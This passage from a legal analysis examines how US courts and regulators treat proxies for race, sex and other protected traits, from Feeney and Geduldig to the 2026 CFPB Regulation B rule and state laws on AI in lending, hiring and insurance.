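Fagan underestimates the company's advantage over plaintiffs. He expects plaintiffs to train their models on public datasets, but these will rarely contain the inputs that a particular lender collects. Calculating proxy power also requires test data that record each applicant's race or sex. A company's developers normally train many versions of a model before choosing one, so comparing the versions' accuracy and effects on each group adds little work. Fagan accepts that testing a model with and without a variable should be inexpensive for an employer. Requiring the company to keep and disclose those comparisons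 would give plaintiffs a starting point, and a judge would not have to decide when a search was thorough enough.

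## How US courts treat close substitutes

American judges usually ask what people intended when they chose a variable, and seldom calculate how closely it tracks a protected trait. The Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment, which binds public bodies, demands a strong justification for sorting people by race or sex. But under *Washington v. Davis* (1976), a neutral rule that burdens one group more violates the Clause only if officials adopted it for a discriminatory purpose. Someone who challenges a close substitute therefore has to show either that it is in effect the trait itself or that officials wanted its effect on the group. A close match between variable and trait helps with either argument, but the leading cases were all decided partly on other grounds.

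### Veterans and men

Massachusetts used to rank every veteran who passed a civil service exam above ordinary nonveteran applicants, whatever their scores. Helen Feeney, a state employee, earned the second-highest score on a 1971 exam for a job with the Board of Dental Examiners but was ranked sixth, behind five male veterans. According to the Supreme Court's *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), over 98 percent of the state's veterans were men when she sued.

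Veteran status was thus a nearly perfect one-way substitute for being a man, but nonveteran status was a poor substitute for being a woman. According to Justice Thurgood Marshall's dissent, 47 percent of men over 18 were veterans, compared with 0.8 percent of women. If the state had equal numbers of adult men and women, about 35 percent of its nonveterans were men, and the correlation between veteran status and sex was only 0.54.

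The Court first asked whether the veterans' preference was covertly a preference for men, and concluded that it hurt too many male nonveterans for anyone to infer that. Justice John Paul Stevens, concurring, compared the 1,867,000 males and 2,954,000 females the law disadvantaged. He thought the numbers were close enough to refute the claim that the law was meant to favor men.

The Court held that the legislature had acted in spite of the law's effect on women, not because of it. When harm to a group is as inevitable as it was here, the Court explained in a footnote, a court can draw "a strong inference" that lawmakers wanted it, but an inference is "a working tool, not a synonym for proof". In this case, the history of the preference outweighed that inference. The law dated from 1896, when it covered only Civil War veterans. That year, only 32 of the 2,031 men who applied for civil service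 jobs were veterans, so the preference could hardly have been designed to exclude women.

Marshall replied that a legislature can want to help one group and hold back another at the same time. Until 1971, Massachusetts had exempted jobs "especially calling for women" from its hiring preference for veterans, which in practice left women with low-grade clerical work. Most states gave veterans a few extra points on the exam, and only four had a preference as sweeping as this one. Marshall would have required the state to prove that sex played no part in its choice.

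Justice Marshall, dissenting in Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney (1979), had the better argument about what the state needed to explain. A wish to reward veterans explains why Massachusetts preferred them, but not why it chose a form of preference that nearly closed its best civil service jobs to women. The majority answered that a milder preference would be no more neutral than an absolute one. That is a fair reply to the claim that veteran status was a disguise for sex, but it does not rule out that someone chose the absolute preference because of its effect on women.

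### Pregnancy and sex

Five years earlier, in *Geduldig v. Aiello* (1974), the Supreme Court had considered pregnancy as a substitute for sex, one that picks out only women but not all of them. California's disability insurance program, funded from workers' wages, paid people who couldn't work because of illness or injury but did not cover normal pregnancy. The majority agreed that only women can become pregnant but held that the exclusion did not classify people by sex. It reasoned that the program divided workers into "pregnant women and nonpregnant persons", and that the second group included women. Both sexes therefore shared in the money the exclusion saved, which the state put at more than $100 million a year. The Court left room to challenge any pregnancy rule that was a mere pretext for discriminating against one sex.

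In Massachusetts, nearly everyone who benefited from the rule was a man, but those it disadvantaged included both men and women. In California, everyone who lost coverage was a woman, but both men and women kept their full coverage. Each time, the Court pointed to the group that included both sexes. On this reasoning, only a two-way perfect substitute, like the changing rooms in the factory example, would count as the trait itself, because a one-way substitute always leaves a mixed group on one side.

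Justice William Brennan's dissent objected that California paid for conditions that affect only or mainly men, such as prostate operations, hemophilia and gout, but not for normal pregnancy. He considered it sex discrimination to treat people differently because of physical characteristics "inextricably linked to one sex." EU law reaches the same result for pregnancy. The majority's one argument that did not depend on how it sorted the workers was that the program did not shortchange women as a whole, since they paid in about 28 percent of the fund and received about 38 percent of the benefits. But an insurer can be generous to women overall and still refuse to cover something because only women need it.

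Two years later, in *General Electric v. Gilbert* (1976), the Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to private employers and held that a company sickness plan did not discriminate by sex when it left out pregnancy. Congress responded with the Pregnancy Discrimination Act of 1978, which defines discrimination "because of sex" in federal employment law to include discrimination because of pregnancy, childbirth or related medical conditions. Employees therefore don't have to prove that these conditions stand in for sex, but a man who loses points for taking paternity leave still has to argue that the leave stands in for his.

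The constitutional ruling in *Geduldig* survived. Siegel (2020), in *The Pregnant Citizen, from Suffrage to the Present*, argued that the Court's later decisions had limited it. However, in *Dobbs* (2022), which ended the constitutional right to abortion, the Court relied on *Geduldig* and repeated the exception for pretexts. *Pregnancy Classifications are Sex-Based Classifications* quotes the *Dobbs* passage as cause for alarm and calls for *Geduldig* to be overruled.

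The Supreme Court (2025) then extended the reasoning beyond pregnancy in *United States v. Skrmetti*. Tennessee forbids doctors to give minors puberty blockers or hormones for gender dysphoria but allows the same drugs for other conditions, such as early puberty. According to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Skrmetti*, the Court acknowledged that only transgender people would seek treatment for the excluded diagnoses. But not all transgender people do, so the people unaffected by the ban include both transgender people and others. The Court cited *Geduldig* for this point and upheld the law.

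Under the same opinion, however, a state may not get around the Constitution "by writing in abstract terms". The Court's example is a ban on marrying "an individual of a different race", which names no race but can't be applied without knowing the race of both partners. Whether a rule can be applied without knowing the trait is a good test for a trait that has merely been relabeled, but it catches very few proxies, because the purpose of a proxy is to be usable without that knowledge.

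### Yarmulkes, boundaries and ancestry

Fagan argues from a proxy's closeness to a trait to intent, building on the Supreme Court's remark that a tax on yarmulkes is a tax on Jews. The remark comes from *Bray v. Alexandria Women's Health Clinic* (1993), in which the people alleging a proxy lost. Abortion clinics sued protesters who had blocked their entrances, relying on a Reconstruction-era statute that required them to prove hostility toward a class of people. The clinics argued that targeting abortion meant targeting women. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, answered that objecting to abortion, unlike taxing yarmulkes, is not irrational in itself, because people oppose abortion for reasons unrelated to their opinion of women.

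Wearing a yarmulke and seeking an abortion are statistically similar substitutes for a protected trait. Nearly everyone who wears a yarmulke is Jewish, and the clinics argued that everyone who seeks an abortion is a woman, but many Jews never wear a yarmulke and many women never seek an abortion. The Court distinguished the two entirely by whether people could plausibly object to the activity for a neutral reason.

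In 1957, Alabama's legislature changed the boundary of the city of Tuskegee from a square to a 28-sided figure. According to the residents who sued, the change removed all but four or five of the city's roughly 400 Black voters and no white voters, which made address an almost perfect substitute for race in both directions. In *Gomillion v. Lightfoot* (1960), the Supreme Court held that these facts, if proved, would amount for practical purposes to "a mathematical demonstration" of a racial purpose. The state had not suggested any other purpose. The Court later cited the case in *Feeney* as an example of a neutral-looking rule that is an obvious pretext.

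Ancestry is the only variable that the Supreme Court has plainly called a proxy for race. Hawaii let only "Hawaiians" vote for the trustees of a state agency that managed programs for their benefit, and defined them as descendants of the people living on the islands in 1778. Harold Rice, whose family had lived there since the nineteenth century, could not vote. Hawaii argued that the definition was not racial, because it would include descendants of anyone living there in 1778, whatever their race, and excluded Polynesians from elsewhere. The Court disagreed in *Rice v. Cayetano* (2000), writing that ancestry "can be a proxy for race" and was one in this case.

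The majority added that a class defined by ancestry does not become neutral just because it leaves out some members of the race. That is hard to reconcile with *Geduldig*, where the pregnancy rule counted as neutral because it left out most women. The most likely explanation is that the Court had direct evidence of Hawaii's purpose and did not need to infer it from how well the definition fitted the race. An earlier draft of the definition used the word "races", and the drafters who changed it to "peoples" said the meaning was the same. In the Court's view, the state had used ancestry to define a race and for a racial purpose.

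### Pensions and cornrows

A similar question arises for private companies in employment law, because disparate treatment under the main federal statutes requires proof that the protected trait motivated the decision. Hazen Paper fired Walter Biggins at 62, a few weeks before he would have reached the ten years of service required for a pension. Years of service correlate with age, since a young worker cannot have served for long. The lower court therefore treated the firing as evidence of age discrimination.

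In *Hazen Paper v. Biggins* (1993), the Supreme Court unanimously held that firing a worker because of his years of service is not, by itself, age discrimination. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that age and years of service are "analytically distinct", so an employer can take account of one while ignoring the other. A 35-year-old who joined at 25 could be close to a pension, while a 60-year-old could have joined last year. Firing Biggins to avoid paying his pension was illegal under the federal pension statute, but that motive did not rest on a belief that older workers are less able.

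The Court then said that the case could have come out differently if the employer had targeted workers near a pension because it supposed they were likely to be old. Pension status would then have been a proxy for age, and the employer would have discriminated by age. The correlation between pension status and age is the same in both versions, but the employer uses pension status for its own sake in one and for what it reveals about age in the other. This is close to the distinction that Prince and Schwarcz draw with a regression.

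Courts sometimes distinguish a variable from a protected trait because the variable is easy to change, a reason that doesn't depend on correlation or purpose. In *Rogers v. American Airlines* (1981), Renee Rogers, a Black woman who wore cornrows to her job at the airline, challenged its ban on all-braided hairstyles. She argued that the style had a special place in the history of Black women in America. A federal trial judge in New York upheld the policy. He reasoned that it applied to everyone and that braids are an "easily changed characteristic", even if people associate them with a particular race. He thought that a ban on Afros might be different, because an Afro is how some people's hair grows.

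Whether a person can change something is a poor guide to whether it stands in for race. Under the judge's reasoning, a bank would have more freedom to use an applicant's current zip code, which the applicant can change by moving, than the high school the applicant attended. Knowing that someone could give up a hairstyle also doesn't explain why an employer wants them to. In 2019 California banned discrimination based on hairstyles associated with race, and more than twenty other states have followed. These laws name a specific substitute, as Congress did with pregnancy.

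### Admissions after *Students for Fair Admissions*

In *Students for Fair Admissions* (2023), the Supreme Court ended race-based admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina and warned against substitutes. Universities may consider what applicants write about how race has affected their lives, but may not use essays "or other means" to rebuild the system the Court struck down. The majority quoted an 1867 case on post-Civil War loyalty oaths: "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly". Fagan observes that the rule is mostly about evidence. For example, a committee may lawfully weigh an applicant's courage, but a court will have to determine whether the committee was weighing courage or race.

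The warning leaves open whether a school may choose a neutral criterion because it expects it to change the racial mix. That question was at issue in two disputes over selective public high schools.

Thomas Jefferson High School for Science and Technology, in Fairfax County, Virginia, dropped its entrance exam in 2020. The school board reserved places for the top 1.5 percent of each middle school's eighth-grade class and gave credit for circumstances such as low family income. Reviewers did not know applicants' names or race. Asian American students' share of offers fell from 73 percent to 54 percent in one year. A trial judge struck the policy down, finding that the board had set out to change the school's racial makeup. A federal appeals court reversed that decision in May 2023.

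The two courts disagreed about what to compare. The appeals court compared Asian American students' share of offers, 54 percent, with their share of applications, about 49 percent, and concluded that the policy had not harmed them. The challengers compared the students' share of offers before and after the policy. Suppose a group makes up half of a school's applicants and wins 75 of its 100 places on merit, and the board then adopts a rule to reduce that number to 51. The appeals court's comparison would show no harm, because the group's share of places would still exceed its share of applicants. Justice Samuel Alito raised this objection when the Supreme Court refused to hear the case in February 2024, writing in a dissent joined by Justice Clarence Thomas that the ruling lets officials discriminate against any group that still does better than others.

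Alito was right about the measure, but a drop in the number of Asian American students admitted doesn't prove a discriminatory purpose. The appeals court also held that wanting to widen access for some students is different from wanting to keep others out. This follows the reasoning in *Feeney*, since the board would be acting in spite of the effect on Asian American students, not because of it. The weakness of the parallel is that Massachusetts wanted to reward veterans whatever their sex. If a board picks middle schools because of their racial makeup, it is using the correlation itself, as in the hypothetical variation on *Hazen Paper* that the Court said would be illegal.

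Boston used zip codes to allocate places at its three selective schools when the pandemic prevented the usual exam. The city filled 20 percent of the places by grades alone and divided the rest among zip codes, within which students competed on grades. White and Asian students' combined share of places fell from 61 to 49 percent. The evidence of motive was stronger than in Virginia, since three members of the school committee had resigned over disparaging remarks about Asian or white residents. A federal appeals court nevertheless upheld the plan, partly because white and Asian students still won more places than their share of the city's school-age population.

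The Supreme Court declined to review that decision in December 2024, and Alito and Thomas again dissented. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately that Boston had already replaced the plan and that nobody should take the refusal as approval. A refusal to hear a case sets no precedent, so the question is still open in most of the country. The Justice Department's August 2026 complaint about essays and first-generation status at Duke's law school raises the same question.

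Neither dispute required anyone to calculate how well a zip code or middle school, both imperfect substitutes, reveals a student's race. If the board wanted a particular racial result, using an imperfect substitute would be enough to make its choice unlawful. Without that aim, even a close substitute might not make the choice unlawful.

### Race, residence and party

Electoral districts group people by address. Neighbors often share both a race and a party, so a district boundary can be a proxy for either. Whether a map sorts voters by race or by party matters in court, because federal judges will not hear complaints that a map favors a party, while sorting voters by race is almost always unconstitutional.

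Race and party preference can overlap heavily. In evidence about Louisiana, as few as 12 percent of white voters supported the candidates whom Black voters preferred. Suppose that a third of a state's voters are Black and the rest are white, and that 90 percent of Black voters and 12 percent of white voters choose Democrats. Then 79 percent of Democratic voters are Black, compared with 5 percent of Republican voters. A mapmaker who moves Democrats out of a district will therefore move mostly Black voters, and the resulting map may look like one drawn to move Black voters out.

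In *Louisiana v. Callais*, decided 6–3 on April 29, 2026, the Supreme Court put the burden of separating race from politics on the people who claim racial discrimination. About a third of Louisiana's residents are Black, and the state had drawn one of its six congressional districts with a Black majority. After a judge found that this map probably violated the Voting Rights Act, the state added a second majority-Black district. The Court struck down the new map as an unconstitutional use of race. It held that the Act had never required the second district because the plaintiffs in the earlier case had not shown that race explained the original map better than politics did.

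Under the decision, such plaintiffs must now produce an alternative map, drawn without using race, that meets all of the state's lawful goals at least as well, including its partisan goals and the protection of particular incumbents. When they present evidence that Black and white voters prefer different candidates, they must control for party. This resembles the test for a mediator. If race is linked to voting only through party, controlling for party removes the link and the plaintiffs lose.

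The Court also says there would be enough evidence for a strong inference that race was the motive if a computer using the state's own criteria produced many maps with majority-minority districts and the state had no legitimate reason for rejecting all of them. The majority thinks the burden is fair because experts can now generate millions of maps, so plaintiffs can easily find a suitable alternative if one exists.

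Justice Elena Kagan's dissent begins with an imaginary state in which one county is 90 percent Black and mostly Democratic, and the five districts around it are 90 percent white and mostly Republican. The legislature cuts the county into six slices and gives one to each new district, so Black voters can no longer elect their preferred candidates. Kagan argues that the new requirements would leave these voters without a remedy, because the legislature could say that it was only weakening Democrats. The majority says that it requires only a strong inference of intent, not proof, but Kagan doubts that lower courts will see much difference between the two.

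Under *Callais*, the requirement makes a discriminatory purpose harder to prove the more closely race matches something the state may lawfully pursue. In the example above, an expert might find a map with the same partisan result and a better racial balance, because 21 percent of Democrats are white. If every Democrat were Black and every Republican white, no such map could exist, and the plaintiffs would be certain to fail. Fagan, by contrast, treats a closer match as stronger evidence of a discriminatory purpose.

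### Closeness as evidence, and models without intent

Much of this case law fits an ordinary rule for weighing evidence, although the Court does not put it in these terms. A judge starts with some odds that officials had a discriminatory purpose, and adjusts them on learning which rule the officials chose:

new odds = old odds × (chance of choosing this rule with the purpose ÷ chance of choosing it without).

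Lawmakers who want to exclude a group are more likely to adopt a rule if it is a close substitute for the trait, because it makes few mistakes. The strength of the evidence depends just as much on how likely lawmakers without that purpose would be to adopt the same rule. For a tax on yarmulkes, that second probability is close to zero, so the ratio of the first to the second is very large. Virtually every state gave veterans some preference, so the ratio for having a preference at all is close to 1. If a judge starts with a 10 percent probability of a discriminatory purpose, a ratio of 10 raises it to 53 percent, while a ratio of 1 leaves it at 10 percent however many of the beneficiaries are men.

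The rule explains why the Court so readily condemned the Tuskegee boundary and why California's savings helped its defense. It also explains why Marshall's point mattered that few states chose a preference as absolute as the one in Massachusetts. It does not explain *Rogers*, or the argument in *Geduldig* about pregnant women and nonpregnant persons, which did not concern evidence of purpose.

A trained model has no purpose of its own, so a court has to look at the purpose of the people who built, bought or kept it. The test in *Feeney* covers a decision-maker who "selected or reaffirmed" a course of action, which could include a public employer that renews its promotion model after an audit shows that it penalizes paternity leave. But an employer that keeps the leave variable because it improves predictions can argue that it acted in spite of the effect on men.

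Such men have a better argument under *Hazen Paper*. An employer discriminates if it assumes that a variable reveals a protected trait and acts on that assumption. A trained model assumes nothing, but if paternity leave improves its predictions only because it identifies men, the model uses the same correlation that the employer may not use. A court could hold that an employer who understands this and uses the model anyway has adopted the assumption. That would extend the decision, which concerned a manager's thinking, and it would not help the men if nobody at the company had asked why the variable worked.

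The comparison of maps in *Callais* suggests another way to prove intent. Suppose an employer's developers trained 200 versions of a model, and 150 of them predict performance as well as the chosen one with a smaller gap between men and women. If the employer cannot explain why it rejected all 150, a court could infer by analogy that it intended the gap. The ruling's restrictions would carry over too. The alternatives would have to serve every lawful goal the employer names. If the plaintiffs could not use the protected trait to build them, they could not use Pope and Sydnor's method, which needs the trait during training. However, *Callais* interprets a voting statute under the Fifteenth Amendment, and judges in employment cases may not follow it.

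Thakur (2026), in *How the Supreme Court and Big Tech Both Weaponize 'Race-Neutrality'*, objects that intent is nearly impossible to show, and that *Callais* brings the law closer to automated content moderation, which applies the same rule to everyone and ignores how race affects the results. The objection is strongest when a learning algorithm picked the substitute and no one noticed. In that case there may be no discriminatory purpose, even if the variable matches the trait exactly, and the person who lost the job or loan would then have a claim only if a statute covers effects as well as purposes.

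## US rules on proxies in lending, hiring and insurance models

Beginning in 1977, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, covered the effects of credit practices as well as their purposes. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed this "effects test", another name for disparate-impact liability, in a rule of April 22, 2026, which took effect on July 21.

The change follows Executive Order 14281 of April 2025, in which President Trump told federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. According to DCI Consulting's *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition*, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission then announced that from September 30, 2025, it would no longer investigate complaints based only on disparate impact. Several states have moved the other way, with rules that depend on how closely a proxy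 tracks a protected trait or how it affects a group.

### What the credit rule still covers

Under the new commentary in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a neutral criterion is unlawful only if it works as a proxy for a protected trait and someone "designed or applied" it "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of that trait. A bank manager who lowers the scores of East High graduates in order to lend less to group B breaks this rule, but a bank does not break it if a model trained to minimize defaults lowers their scores, even if the scores are identical in both cases.

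The rule sets no minimum correlation. It bars a lender from using even a weak substitute for race that was chosen to sort people by race, but allows a perfect one if nobody intended that. A close correlation can still be evidence of intent. The Bureau declined industry commenters' request to state that statistical imbalances alone cannot prove disparate treatment, leaving the question to the courts. Applicants can therefore argue, as Fagan does, that a lender who relied on a very close substitute must have known it was sorting people by race. *Feeney* would probably be an obstacle, because the Court held there that knowing the effect was not enough to show a purpose.

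The Bureau also deleted a sentence warning that neutral factors in credit-scoring systems could be challenged under the effects test. Under the rest of that comment, a statistically sound scoring system may use age but no other protected trait, and it may not count an elderly applicant's age against them. According to the comment, scoring systems generally treat applicants "objectively" and so avoid disparate treatment, though it could still occur when staff combine the score with their own discretion. This reasoning makes sense for a scorecard with a dozen hand-picked inputs, but it does not account for a model that learns a proxy for race and applies it consistently to everyone.

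Many commenters argued that intent is especially hard to prove when an AI model makes the decision. The CFPB replied that liability for unequal effects may burden AI developers and so hold back models that could expand access to credit. It added that leaving neutral policies with unequal effects unpunished is "a choice of Congress".

The Bureau expects lenders to save money on testing and auditing models for disparate impact. It concedes that some consumers may be more likely to be refused credit or to pay more for it, and will have fewer ways to seek redress, but thinks the Fair Housing Act and state laws will limit the harm. However, the Fair Housing Act helps only with mortgages and other housing-related credit. For credit cards, car loans and personal loans, a borrower who wants to challenge disparate impact without relying on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has to turn to state law,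 according to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*.

### The argument over the statute

The Bureau bases the change mainly on the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court held that discrimination laws cover disparate impact if they refer to "the consequences of actions and not just to the mindset of actors" and if that reading fits their purpose. The Fair Housing Act meets this test because it forbids people to "otherwise make unavailable" a home on the basis of race. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders only to "discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of race, sex and other traits, and the Bureau says this wording does not refer to consequences.

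The old effects test rested on committee reports. In 1976 a Senate committee wrote that courts and agencies were free to look at the effects of a lender's practices, and cited *Griggs* as a guide. The Bureau considers this too little to outweigh the statute's text.

Critics have a good reply in *Inclusive Communities*, where the Court also applied disparate impact to a second section of the Fair Housing Act. That section covers mortgages and, like the credit statute, forbids discrimination without mentioning effects. The Bureau answers that the section has effects-based wording nearby and an exemption for property appraisers that would be pointless if it covered only intentional discrimination. The credit statute has neither. That difference is real, but the Bureau is relying on wording the credit statute lacks, and the evidence against its reading includes a committee's reference to the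 leading disparate-impact case.

Critics also point out that a court setting punitive damages under the credit statute must consider how far the violation was intentional, which suggests that a violation can be unintentional. The Bureau replies that this requirement may refer to degrees of intent, such as recklessness.

The Bureau also worries that lenders who fear disparate-impact claims will monitor their results by race and adjust their policies to even them out. It suspects this violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Opponents objected that the Bureau had given no examples of lenders doing this, and that credit differs from college admissions because a loan to one applicant need not prevent a loan to another.

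Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it. The law firm Orrick (2025) reports that 21 state attorneys general urged the Bureau in December 2025 to drop the changes to disparate impact. The Bureau adopted the rule as proposed.

Two lawsuits have followed. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs sued in Washington, D.C., on May 27, 2026. Two of the plaintiffs are private companies, BLDS, which does statistical analysis for banks and other clients, and SolasAI, which develops software (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule*, 2026). The plaintiffs did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so the rule stays in force while the case proceeds. Written arguments run until January 12, 2027. Consumer Finance Monitor expects the dispute to reach the Supreme Court and thinks the conservative majority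 may well side with the Bureau.

The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups filed the second suit in Massachusetts on October 29, 2026. A lawyer for the plaintiffs argues in the announcement, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), that credit discrimination persists "in new and disguised ways" in the age of AI.

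Until a court rules, borrowers can still bring disparate-impact claims under the credit statute itself. They would have to persuade a judge to reject the Bureau's reading of the statute. Judges are free to do so because the Supreme Court has required them since 2024 to interpret statutes for themselves.

### One definition for opposite complaints

The Bureau's wording about proxies is almost the same as that of an earlier memorandum, *Guidance for Recipients of Federal Funding Regarding Unlawful Discrimination*, which Attorney General Pam Bondi issued on July 29, 2025. But the memorandum is aimed at diversity programs. Its examples of potentially unlawful proxies include a university asking job applicants about their "lived experience" or "cultural competence" to judge their race, and an organization recruiting in certain areas mainly because of who lives there.

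Suppose a bank refuses loans in the part of town that is 80 percent group B, while a federally funded charity offers scholarships only there. If each chose the area because group B families live in it, both have used an unlawful proxy under this definition. If the bank's model excluded the area based on past defaults and the charity chose it because of low incomes, neither has. The same test therefore applies whether the concern is that zip codes are used to exclude minorities or to admit them.

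In practice the test is easier to use against the charity, because an organization that wants a more diverse intake tends to say so in its plans and grant applications. But nobody writes down the reason a model gives weight to a zip code, and often nobody knows it.

The memorandum also goes further than the credit rule. In it, a neutral criterion becomes legally problematic if an organization selects it because it correlates with a protected trait, and acting with an "intent to influence demographic representation" risks breaking the law. The memorandum leaves little room for the distinction that a federal appeals court drew between widening access for some students and keeping others out when it upheld Thomas Jefferson High School's admissions policy.

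It might even apply to removing a proxy, if read broadly. A bank that drops zip code from its model because the variable lowers Black applicants' scores is trying to influence who gets loans. The bank could answer that it has given nobody a preference, since two applicants who differ only in race still get the same score. That is a good answer, but the bank would have to defend its motive, which it would not have had to do if it had kept zip code in the model.

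Federal advice on testing is also inconsistent. The Office of the Attorney General recommends that organizations "rigorously evaluate and document" whether neutral criteria are proxies before using them. Lenders asked the Bureau to confirm that they could keep estimating the makeup of their applicant pool for such checks. It declined, saying this guidance would be too detailed for a regulation.

The Bureau's 2026 rule bars for-profit lenders from using race or sex to decide who is eligible for special lending programs, which are meant to reach underserved borrowers. The Bureau suggests that a lender could keep much of a race-based program by opening it to all disadvantaged borrowers. But if the lender chooses that criterion to keep helping the same racial group, it may be using a proxy for race with the intent that the same rule forbids.

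In answer to the charge of favoritism, the Bureau quotes the Supreme Court's statement that equal protection is "universal in its application", and concludes that it makes no difference which group a preference favors. In September 2026, the Attorneys General of Massachusetts and 13 other states replied in *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* that civil rights laws "do not pit some people against others", and that looking at effects can expose well-disguised intentional discrimination. They add that neither the President nor a federal agency can rewrite a statute by memorandum. Their guidance describes existing law and creates no new duties, but it warns companies in those states that a practice can be unlawful because of either its intent or its effect.

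### State rules based on closeness or effect

An Illinois law enacted in August 2024 and in effect since January 1, 2026, bars employers from using AI that results in discrimination, according to AGORA's *Illinois Public Act 103-0804*. Employers also may not "use zip codes as a proxy" for protected classes in hiring, promotion, discipline and other employment decisions, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of HB 3773*. Read literally, the zip code ban applies whether or not an employer uses AI.

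The law bans zip codes only as a proxy, so a company could presumably still use them to check whether an applicant lives near enough to reach a night shift. The difficult case is a model in which zip codes carry weight because they reflect a mixture of things, such as commuting time and race. The ban on discriminatory effects may settle many such cases without anyone having to decide whether the zip code was a proxy. It would also cover a model that used high schools in place of zip codes, which the zip code ban would not.

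California employment rules that took effect on October 1, 2025 define a proxy as a characteristic or category "closely correlated with a basis protected by the Act", as quoted in DCI Consulting's *CA FEHA Amendments Cheat Sheet* (2026). An earlier draft required only that the characteristic be "correlated" with a protected trait, according to Mondaq's *The Civil Rights Department's Upcoming Regulation Updates on Automated Decision Making*. With enough records, nearly everything an employer knows about an applicant would have met that definition.

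The word "closely" fixes that but brings back the problem with correlations. The paternity-leave column in the earlier example has a correlation of only 0.33 with sex, which an employer's expert could call modest, even though all 100 leave-takers are men, as the men's expert could point out. A definition that also counted as a proxy any value held almost entirely by one group would avoid this dispute.

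California employers may not use an automated system or a selection criterion, including a proxy, that discriminates on a protected basis, according to Mondaq's *California Adopts New Employment AI Regulations Effective October 1, 2025*. A proxy can therefore be challenged, but whether it is unlawful depends on the result of using it. Employers must also keep data from automated decisions for at least four years, according to the California Civil Rights Department's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025). This requirement may help rejected applicants more than the explicit mention of proxies does, because they can hardly show that a model relied on a proxy if the records are gone.

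New Jersey's rule, adopted on December 15, 2025, focuses on effects and covers lending, housing and employment. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it on September 3, 2026. As Romero (2026) reports in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, the association says that under the rule, lenders must prove there was no less discriminatory way to reach their goal, and challengers can rely on census figures instead of data on a lender's own applicants. It argues that the surest way to avoid liability is to make race-conscious choices, which federal law forbids.

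The complaint about census figures is reasonable, since a lender's applicants may differ a good deal from the local population. The larger argument depends on what counts as race-conscious. A lender that approved weaker applications from one group would be treating people differently by race, but a lender that switched to an equally accurate model with a smaller gap between groups would have considered race only when choosing between the two models.

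Other states have taken different approaches. In 2026, the Illinois legislature passed a bill to add disparate impact to the state's Human Rights Act (Illinois Department of Human Rights, *Illinois General Assembly Approves SB3777 to Preserve and Strengthen Civil Rights Protections*, 2026). A similar effort in Delaware stalled, according to the lenders' trade group AFSA (*September White Paper*, 2026). Texas forbids developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, but under its statute, as quoted by the National Law Review, a disparate impact is "not sufficient by itself" to show that intent.

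A 2021 Colorado statute covers insurers that use outside consumer data or models built on such data. To count as unfair discrimination under the statute, the data or model must correlate with a protected trait and lead to a disproportionately negative outcome for the group. That outcome must also exceed "the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice", which includes losses and underwriting costs.

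Colorado's definition is better suited to catching prices that are too high for a group than prices that depend on identifying its members. Suppose members of group B cost an insurer $100 a year more in claims than other customers, and a model that uses shopping data charges them $160 more on average. Under that definition, the extra $60 would count against the insurer. If the model charged them exactly $100 more, the insurer would probably comply, even if the shopping data predicted claims only by revealing who belonged to group B, which Prince and Schwarcz would call proxy discrimination.

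### Workday and Earnest

The most important American lawsuit over hiring software, *Mobley v. Workday*, has not yet produced a ruling on what a proxy is. The plaintiffs sued in 2023, alleging that the software Workday sells to employers for screening job applicants discriminates against Black applicants, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, refused to dismiss the case in 2024.

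On June 22, 2026, Judge Lin mostly rejected Workday's attempt to throw out later additions to the suit over its job-screening software (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). One surviving claim is that the software can weed out applicants through "proxy indicators" of disability and illness, such as gaps in their employment history. The ruling lets the plaintiffs pursue this claim, but they still have to show that the software uses such gaps and that doing so harms disabled applicants. Workday denies the allegations and says its technology considers only job qualifications.

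An employment gap is a very imperfect substitute for disability, because people also stop working to raise children, study or look for another job. Suppose 15 percent of applicants have a disability, and 40 percent of them have a gap, compared with 20 percent of everyone else. Then only about a quarter of the applicants with gaps are disabled, and the correlation between having a gap and being disabled is weak, at 0.17. A filter that rejected everyone with a gap would still reject disabled applicants at twice the rate of others.

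The plaintiffs are suing under the Americans with Disabilities Act, which forbids employment standards that "have the effect of discrimination on the basis of disability". The statute suits their claim because a weak proxy can have that effect even if nobody intended it. The CFPB cited this wording when it explained why the credit statute is different.

Massachusetts settled its case against Earnest Operations in July 2025, so no court decided whether the disputed variable, the average loan default rate for an applicant's college, was a proxy for race.

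On a disparate-impact theory, the state had to show that using the default rate of an applicant's college burdened Black and Hispanic applicants without enough justification. A court might not have needed to decide why that rate predicted an applicant's own default. The reason, perhaps that graduates of colleges with high default rates earn less whatever their race, would have mattered mainly to the company's defense. Under the 2026 federal rule, by contrast, the variable would be lawful unless somebody chose or used it intending to treat applicants differently by race.

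### The lenders' "close proxy"

Lenders have developed their own tests for deciding which variables to keep out of a model. Upstart, an American company that uses machine learning to assess loan applicants, describes one in *Detecting and eliminating proxies in underwriting models*. Under this test, a variable is a proxy if its predictive power comes "mostly" from its correlation with a protected trait and not from a valid credit characteristic.

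Upstart gives the example of a model that links the first names James and Mary to lower repayment rates than Michael and Jessica. James and Mary were the most common baby names in the 1950s, and Michael and Jessica in the 1990s, so the names would indicate age and would not help predict repayment among people of the same age.

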